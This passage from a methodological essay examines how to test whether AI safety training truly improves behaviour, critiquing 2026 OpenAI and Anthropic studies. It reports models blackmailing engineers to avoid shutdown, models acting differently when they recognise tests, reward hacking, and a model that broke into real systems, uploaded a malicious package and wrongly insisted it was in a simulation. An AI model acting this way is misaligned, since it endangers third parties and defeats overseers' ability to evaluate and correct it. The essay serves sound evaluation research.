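Later results suggest that greater capability doesn't reliably raise safety scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the knowledge of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With twice as many models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which rates responses on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

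For agents, a loss of ability can look like a gain in safety. AgentHarm scores a model as safer the less of a harmful task it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents that control robots. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of cases at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. It never refused, so refusals don't explain the lower rates. A training change that made such an agent less capable would improve its score on any benchmark that counts only completed harm.

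A different scoring method produces the opposite error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The measured harm rate of one Qwen model rose from 27% to 49%. SafeLoRA, a training method meant to preserve safety, lowered it to 4.5%, but it also made the replies more coherent, so part of the drop may reflect better readability rather than better safety.

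These errors are easier to see if a developer records refusals, failed attempts and incoherent replies separately instead of combining them into one score. *SABER*'s benchmark does this for coding agents, with one label for whether the agent did something unsafe and another for how its work ended, such as completing the task, stopping for safety reasons or failing because it lacked the ability.

### Models that recognise a test

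Because all benchmarks are tests, a training change could raise every score without any improvement in ordinary use. This could happen if the change made the model better at recognising tests and the model behaved more safely when it recognised one. Training on data that resembles the tests could have this effect.

Models change their behaviour when they are more aware of being tested, though not always for the better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who artificially altered this awareness. The models' safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. The paper also cites evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues that knowledge about evaluations, acquired in training, may make models act more safely even when their written reasoning never mentions a test. Reading the reasoning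 is therefore not enough to rule out this effect.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

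Anthropic attributes the audits' failure to never having tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This explanation is simpler than the possibility that the models recognised the audits and behaved well, though it does not rule that out. Because all the existing tests left out this situation, agreement among them could not reveal the gap.

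In the follow-up, a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems.

### Subtracting a common error

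A developer who can't rule out a shared error can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the result. Suppose the change did nothing except add the same error, δ, to every score. Subtracting δ from all eighteen paired differences would then leave only noise, and the sign-flip test would be valid for the adjusted differences. To find the smallest δ that could explain the result, the developer raises δ until the test's p-value exceeds 0.05.

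The table applies this to the six-pair example. It sums the raw differences instead of ranks because the error is in points. With three benchmarks, each pair's total falls by 3δ.

| Common error δ | Pair totals after subtraction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 8, 11, 10, 9, 6 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 2.4 | 1.8, 0.8, 3.8, 2.8, 1.8, −1.2 | 3/64 = 0.047 |
| 2.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 | 5/64 = 0.078 |

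The p-value stays at 3/64 until the common error reaches just below 2.5 points, where the result fails. The average gain is 2.9 points. More pairs with the same average gain could raise this limit toward 2.9 but never above it, because a common error of that size would account for the whole gain.

Claims about single benchmarks fail at smaller shared errors. The result for A fails at an error of 1 point, and the results for B and C fail at half a point. In the offset variant, where C falls and a fourth benchmark rises, the combined result fails at 0.75 points. That result has the same original p-value as the six-pair example, 1/64, and withstands as much bias in the choice of runs. A small p-value and a high Gamma therefore don't guarantee much protection against a shared error.

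The errors need not be equal, because only their sum over the three benchmarks matters for the combined test, and the limit is 7.5 points per pair. A judge that scored only A and B would have to inflate each by 3.75 points to reach that limit. Extra strictness that raised A and B and lowered C by the same amount would partly cancel out, so it would have to move each score by 7.5 points. Since the developer observed a gain of 2.8 points on C, some other effect would then have had to raise C by more than 10 points.

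An error of 2.5 points is more plausible from some sources than from others. Raising a judge's specificity from 0.86 to 0.90, as in the earlier example, lowers the uncorrected harm rate by 3.6 points. An error of that size on all three benchmarks would undo the result.

### Breaking up the shared error

Using a different judge for each benchmark reduces the chance that one judge's preferences will bias all the scores in the same direction. But different judges can still make the same mistakes, especially if they are versions of the same underlying model. The developer can also have several judges score every reply, which requires no new training runs. In one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, a harmfulness judge and a compliance judge gave conflicting results on whether a small Llama model was getting safer as fine-tuning continued. Such a conflict doesn't show which judge is right,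 but it gives the developer a reason not to rely on either alone.

A benchmark gives stronger protection if the unwanted cause would move its score in the opposite direction from the others, as C does against extra strictness. The sycophancy test in Ren and colleagues' study might do the same for general ability, but the developer should first check that its negative correlation with general ability still holds in current models. This check needs more than a few models. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise harmless actions in records of agents' work when they used seven models, but 0.02 when they used 18.

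Outcomes that the change should not affect, such as accuracy in arithmetic, success at harmless tasks or the length of replies, can also help estimate the size of a shared error. If greater general ability would raise arithmetic and safety scores equally, the developer could subtract the rise in arithmetic from the safety scores for each pair. Finding no change in a small sample is weak evidence. Wang, Han and colleagues found no link between three safety benchmarks and task success after controlling for knowledge, but with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more.

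For errors by the judge, the most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

average judge score + average of (human score − judge score) in the sample

The developer can calculate this correction separately for the changed models and the baselines, so the judge's error rates don't have to be the same for every model. Ameur and colleagues compared a more efficient version with the fixed correction in a simulation of four agents. The fixed correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. Focusing the audit on the hardest replies to predict helped only a little. In another of their simulations, a plain random sample had a variance less than 8% above that of the best possible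 allocation.

An audit has to be fairly large to detect a small error. In the *SARSteer* check, people and the judge disagreed about 46 of 500 replies. At that rate, people would have to label about 750 replies from the changed models and 750 from the baselines to rule out a 2.5-point difference in judge error, even if they found no difference. The developer should fix the size of the audit before it starts. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every new case, the interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulated audits.

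Human labels can't correct for a model that behaves differently in tests, because the labellers see only its test replies. To avoid this, the developer could randomly assign real users' requests to the changed model or its baseline and audit a sample of the replies. This would be reasonable for harmless requests like those in benchmark C. For requests like those in A and B, a wrong answer could give a real user dangerous help, so the developer would still have to rely mainly on tests.

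## Published claims of broad improvement

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several studies of whether one training change can improve many kinds of behaviour at once. Some report large gains, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many models the researchers trained, what they compared them with, and how closely the benchmarks resembled the training data.

### Gains on 44 of 53 benchmarks

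The broadest claim comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether using reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour in a small part of training would improve a model's behaviour in general. A language model wrote the practice conversations. Each one combined one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, with one of twelve domains, such as medicine or law, and came with criteria for grading the reply. These conversations made up 5% of the changed model's training, and the rest was ordinary data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on ordinary data.

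The researchers then compared the two models on 53 benchmarks from outside the training data, covering deception, health advice, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and other behaviour. They oriented every score so that higher is better. The changed model did better on 44 of the 53 benchmarks, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

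The paper does not name the three benchmarks that fell significantly or give the size of any of the losses, so readers can't run a non-inferiority test. The losses may be trivial, but readers can't tell from the average. An average gain of 9.1 points over 53 benchmarks could include a 40-point loss on one of them if the other 52 gained about 10 points on average.

The paper describes one model of each kind and does not state how many training runs the researchers did. Its error bars reflect variation between samples, not between runs. The 30 significant gains are therefore good evidence about the two finished models, but not about the training method.

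### How surprising 44 gains are

The simplest test of such a count is a sign test across benchmarks. If the change did nothing and each benchmark score were equally likely to rise or fall, the number of gains would behave like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The paper's abstract reports gains on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks. The probability of 40 or more heads in 50 independent tosses is about 1 in 80,000. The exact count is 44 gains out of 53, and the probability of 44 or more heads in 53 tosses is about 1 in 1.6 million.

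These figures do not hold if the benchmarks overlap. Suppose the 50 benchmarks were five tests, each copied ten times. Forty gains would then mean that four of the five tests improved, and the probability of at least four heads in five tosses is 6/32, or 0.19. With ten distinct tests, each copied five times, forty gains would mean that eight improved, and the probability of at least eight heads in ten tosses is 0.055.

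Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how similar their benchmarks are by scoring 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and calculating the rank correlation between each pair. The average was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the overlap is weak but real. They conclude that alignment evaluations "are not independent", while OpenAI's summary of the work, also by Jagadeesh and colleagues, calls the 44 improved measures "independently constructed". Both descriptions can be true, because one lucky training run can raise scores on two benchmarks even if different people built them without consulting each other.

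Even a correlation of 0.107 between benchmarks matters when there are 53 of them. The table assumes that the change had no effect, the noise is normally distributed, and every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation.

| Correlation between benchmarks | Effective number of benchmarks | Chance of 44 or more gains out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 0.107 | 8.1 | about 1 in 90 |
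| 0.3 | 3.2 | about 1 in 11 |

The correct row is unknown, because the 0.107 comes from differences between released models and not from differences between runs of the same training.

A test that swaps the labels of the changed model and the baseline on all benchmarks at once would not require this correlation. But with only one changed model and one baseline, there are just two possible labelings, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/2.

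### The study's other models

Three further models in the study make luck a less convincing explanation. One received the beneficial-trait training without any conversations about health or science, and still improved on health benchmarks. Another received the training only in health conversations, and beat the baseline on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health. Its average gain on those 19 was 11.3 points, and 14 gains and one loss were significant. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

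The third model trained on the same conversations as the original changed model, but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of ten representative benchmarks, while the original changed model improved significantly on seven. This comparison separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the conversations. The third model is also the nearest thing in the study to a second baseline. If scores varied widely between runs, it would probably have differed more from the baseline.

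The three models trained for beneficial behaviour share a baseline, though, so if that baseline scored poorly by chance, all three would look better than they are. The helpfulness model provides some protection against this, but only on ten benchmarks.

An exact test can combine some of these runs. The study has medical question-answering scores for four relevant models, two with the beneficial reward (the original and the one without health and science) and two without it (the baseline and the helpfulness model). If the reward made no difference, every pair of models would be equally likely to have the top two scores. There are six possible pairs, so even if the two models with the reward scored highest, p would be 1/6, or 0.17. One more model of each kind could lower p to 1/20, or 0.05, and two more of each could lower it to 1/70.

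### What else could have raised the scores

The refusal rate rose from 13.2% for the baseline to 23.9% for the changed model on the alignment benchmarks, and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations. Some of the extra refusals may have been right, but a developer who allowed everyday refusals to rise by at most 1 percentage point could not have passed this change.

To find out whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model had refused. The changed model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11.0 points. But seven of the 20 directly test the traits that the training rewarded, and scores on those rose by an average of 19.9 points. Scores rose on 12 of the other 13, and the average gain across the 13 was 6.1 points, which is still a broad improvement but about half the average for all 20.

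On some benchmarks, almost no gain remains when refusals are excluded. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning fell by 0.3 points, and the score on a test of scheming (covert rule-breaking) rose by 0.2 points. Refusals had become more common on both benchmarks, so they may account for most of any gain in the full results. The check is imperfect because the changed model's refusals partly determined which prompts stayed in the comparison, and those prompts may not be typical.

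The changed model also scored higher on tests of general ability. It beat the baseline by 4.7 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by 7.1 points on a test of software engineering, both significant differences. Its gains of 4.8 points in competition mathematics and 1.2 in following instructions were not significant. The paper fairly presents these results as evidence that alignment training does not reduce capability. But they also complicate the main claim, because there is no obvious reason for training in honesty and caution to improve software engineering by 7 points. Perhaps the traits help with technical work, or perhaps this run happened to turn out better than the baseline. A better run could also have raised scores on many of the 53 benchmarks.

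The four ability scores rose by an average of about 4.5 points. If greater ability had raised every alignment score by the same amount, it would account for about half of the 9.1-point gain. That assumption is crude and probably overstates ability's contribution, since ability explains only part of what alignment benchmarks have in common. Across the 13 OpenAI models, adjusting for ability reduced the average correlation between evaluations from 0.107 to 0.063.

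The remaining worry is that the changed model got better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 benchmarks use prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like tests. The paper gives results for those 16 and for all 53, so readers can work out the results for the other 37 by subtraction.

| Benchmarks | Number | Improved | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real use | 16 | 14 | 3.6 |
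| Other prompts | 37 | 30 | 11.5 |
| All | 53 | 44 | 9.1 |

About the same share of benchmarks improved in both groups, which counts against the idea that the gains exist only in tests. But the average gain was 3.6 on real prompts and 9.1 on the others. This gap could arise because the model recognises tests, or because it already behaves well on most real prompts and so has less room to improve on them. The 3.6 is the better guide to how much users would benefit.

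One of the paper's comparisons also uses a less suitable baseline. After further training on bad medical advice, the changed model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's score fell by 0.36. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result preliminary.

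For the two finished models, the data support the claims that the average rose and that at least some benchmarks improved, but the three significant losses contradict the claim that every benchmark improved. Judging whether every loss was tolerable would require knowing the sizes of the losses. The extra models and the helpfulness control make it likely that the training method has a real benefit, but no valid test on the published results could confirm this at the 0.05 level.

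### Training close to the test

A change can also improve the benchmarks that prompted it and little else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and can blackmail the engineer to prevent it. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across this scenario and two others, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

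The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas similar to those in the test, with replies in which the model did not misbehave. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies under instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. With the best version of those instructions, this lowered the rate to about 3%.

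Neither figure was evidence of a general improvement, because training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour and so makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

In a different data set, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on only 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this data matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of invented dilemmas. It also produced the best overall result on an older version of the wider assessment.

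The held-out assessment tests an elaborate prediction in Fisher's sense. If a model has become better behaved in general, its score should also rise on tests that look nothing like its training. Training on either data set nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the original scenarios, but only one of them also raised the held-out score.

A combined test could easily have missed the difference. Suppose Anthropic had repeated the first kind of training in six pairs of runs and counted the three scenarios and the wider assessment as four equally weighted benchmarks. Consistent gains on the three scenarios would very probably have produced a significant result even if results on the wider assessment had not improved. Benchmarks that resemble the training data need to be grouped separately or left out of the test. Jagadeesh and colleagues followed this rule when they left their own trait evaluation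 out of the 53.

The researchers tried eight sets of instructions for generating replies, and the 3% comes from the best one. Choosing the best of eight is unlikely to explain a drop from 15% to 3% by itself, but scores on the wider assessment are a fairer guide, as long as nobody used them to choose the data.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original scenarios, so they can no longer be used to distinguish a changed model from its baseline.

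### Adding a model that should get worse

OpenAI designed another study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), in a way that made a false success easier to notice. It examines midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on a large body of text and its later training to be useful. The idea is that models learn how AI systems behave partly from what people write about them, so training on text about well-behaved AI might make a model behave well.

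The researchers trained three models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 invented documents in which an AI chooses to act well, and the second on the same number in which an AI chooses to act badly. The third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training. If the idea is right, the first model should behave best and the second worst.

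The scores came out in that order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but not on seven chat evaluations. The model that had read about good behaviour did better than the one that had read about bad behaviour on a blackmail scenario and worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The two scored about the same on the other five. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly.

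Both models that had read documents scored at least as high as the third on all seven chat evaluations. The good behaviour in the first model's documents can't explain this pattern, because the second model's documents, which were about badly behaved AI, produced much the same one. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment of any kind may have made the subject more prominent to the model. If OpenAI had trained only the first and third models, it would have found no losses on seven benchmarks and substantial gains on two, which would have looked like a coherent success.

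The helpfulness control in the beneficial-trait study has a similar purpose. Training on the same conversations with a different reward brought no significant gains, so the conversations themselves don't explain the improvement. This makes the study's result more credible than a count of 44 gains alone would.

OpenAI's midtraining result is also tentative because each condition had only one run. Three models can finish in six orders, so the predicted order on the multiple-choice questions would have a probability of 1/6 even if midtraining did nothing. The agents did not differ significantly, but that does not show that the documents had no effect on them. OpenAI calls the findings early negative results and notes that they cover only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

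### Four runs for each condition

Anthropic's study of midtraining comes closest to an adequate test of a training method. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that discuss a model spec, a written description of how a model should behave and why, and then on conversations that followed the spec. In the main test, the model works as an email agent, discovers a plan to replace it, and could prevent this by doing harm.

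The researchers used two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which the models acted harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

The conversations with written reasoning are the fairest baseline, because they follow an existing method called deliberative alignment. The new method's drops from the starting rate look similar on the two models, at 63 points on Qwen2.5 and 47 on Qwen3, but its advantage over this baseline is 43 points on Qwen2.5 and only 7 on Qwen3.

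Each condition had four training seeds, and the error bars reflect the variation between them, so they describe the training method. The bars extend one standard error on each side. With only four runs, a bar of that length contains the true average about 61% of the time if the averages follow a normal distribution. A 95% interval would be 3.2 times as long.

Whether four runs are enough depends on the pairing. If the researchers matched the runs by seed, the one-sided p-value could not be below 1/16, or 0.063. If the eight runs shared only the starting model, any four of them could equally well have been the ones with spec documents. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight, so a complete separation would give p = 1/70, or 0.014.

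Combining the two starting models would give a stronger test. The minimum p-value would be 1/256 with matched runs, which form eight pairs, and 1/4,900 with unmatched runs. All four runs on Qwen2.5 very likely beat all four baselines, since the average gap is 43 points. The gap on Qwen3 is 7 points, so some runs may overlap. The test needs the rate for each seed, so the averages and error bars in the blog post are not enough.

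Li, Wichers and colleagues also varied the number of training conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that adding the spec documents helped at every size, but they used only one seed for this experiment. Its error bands look much like the error bars elsewhere in the post, but they show variation between evaluations and not how much the results would change in a second training run.

A smaller experiment in the same study tested a different prediction for each of two Llama models. The researchers trained both models on identical conversations expressing a taste for certain cheeses. Before that, they trained one on documents that explained the taste by a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained it by a preference for American things. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions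 on politics. Training on extra documents in general might have raised both scores in both models, but it would be unlikely to make each model adopt the value from its own documents.

The results on harmful behaviour all concern one type of failure, so they support a claim about agents that face replacement, not about the models' safety in general. A team at Google DeepMind has since adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash and found that training on conversations effectively instilled chosen traits, even in situations unlike those in the training data. This is some evidence that the method works on another developer's models.

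### What a paper would have to publish

No AI study seems to have used the coherent signed rank statistic, or a sensitivity analysis with Gamma, to judge a training change, but this is based on only a few searches, which could easily have missed one. Both methods need several pairs of runs, which most of these studies did not have. Even with enough runs, readers could not apply either method to a study that reports only averages. The table lists what they would need.

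| Information | What readers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Every run's score on every benchmark, including those that fell | Reverse whole pairs, apply closed testing and estimate how errors correlate |
| How the developer paired the runs and chose which got the change | Decide whether a coin toss justifies the test or a Gamma analysis is needed |
| The benchmarks, directions, weights and margins, with proof that they preceded the results | Test for non-inferiority and rule out a favourable selection |
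| Discarded runs, and the number of checkpoints and tuning attempts on each side | Judge whether one side had more chances to do well |
| Refusals, failed attempts and incoherent replies, counted separately | See whether refusing or failing produced the gain |
| Human labels for a random sample of replies from both sides | Correct for errors by the automated judge |

The first item fits on two or three pages, since twelve runs on 53 benchmarks give 636 numbers. If a developer can do only one run of each kind, the difference and p-value for each benchmark are still worth publishing. Readers could check the size of every loss and count how many benchmarks improved, although only for those two finished models.

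The list of benchmarks matters because researchers often have to drop some. Jagadeesh and colleagues report gains on nine of ten "retained" internal health evaluations, those for which both models had results at the final training step. Missing results are a sensible reason to leave out the other evaluations, but readers need to know how many were left out and what any partial results were.

Papers should also state their benchmark settings. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that scores on mathematical reasoning benchmarks are highly sensitive to random seeds, prompt wording, sampling settings, and even hardware and software. If the changed model and its baseline ran under different settings, the difference between their scores may be unrelated to training.

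Extra training is the largest cost. A one-sided test needs at least five pairs, so OpenAI would have needed at least four more of each model in the beneficial-trait study. That may be too expensive for a large model, and a developer might reasonably repeat the training on a smaller model and limit the claim to models of that size. Fine-tuning is much cheaper. Training six models on Anthropic's 3-million-token advice data would take 18 million tokens, less than the 30 million used to train a single model on the invented dilemmas.
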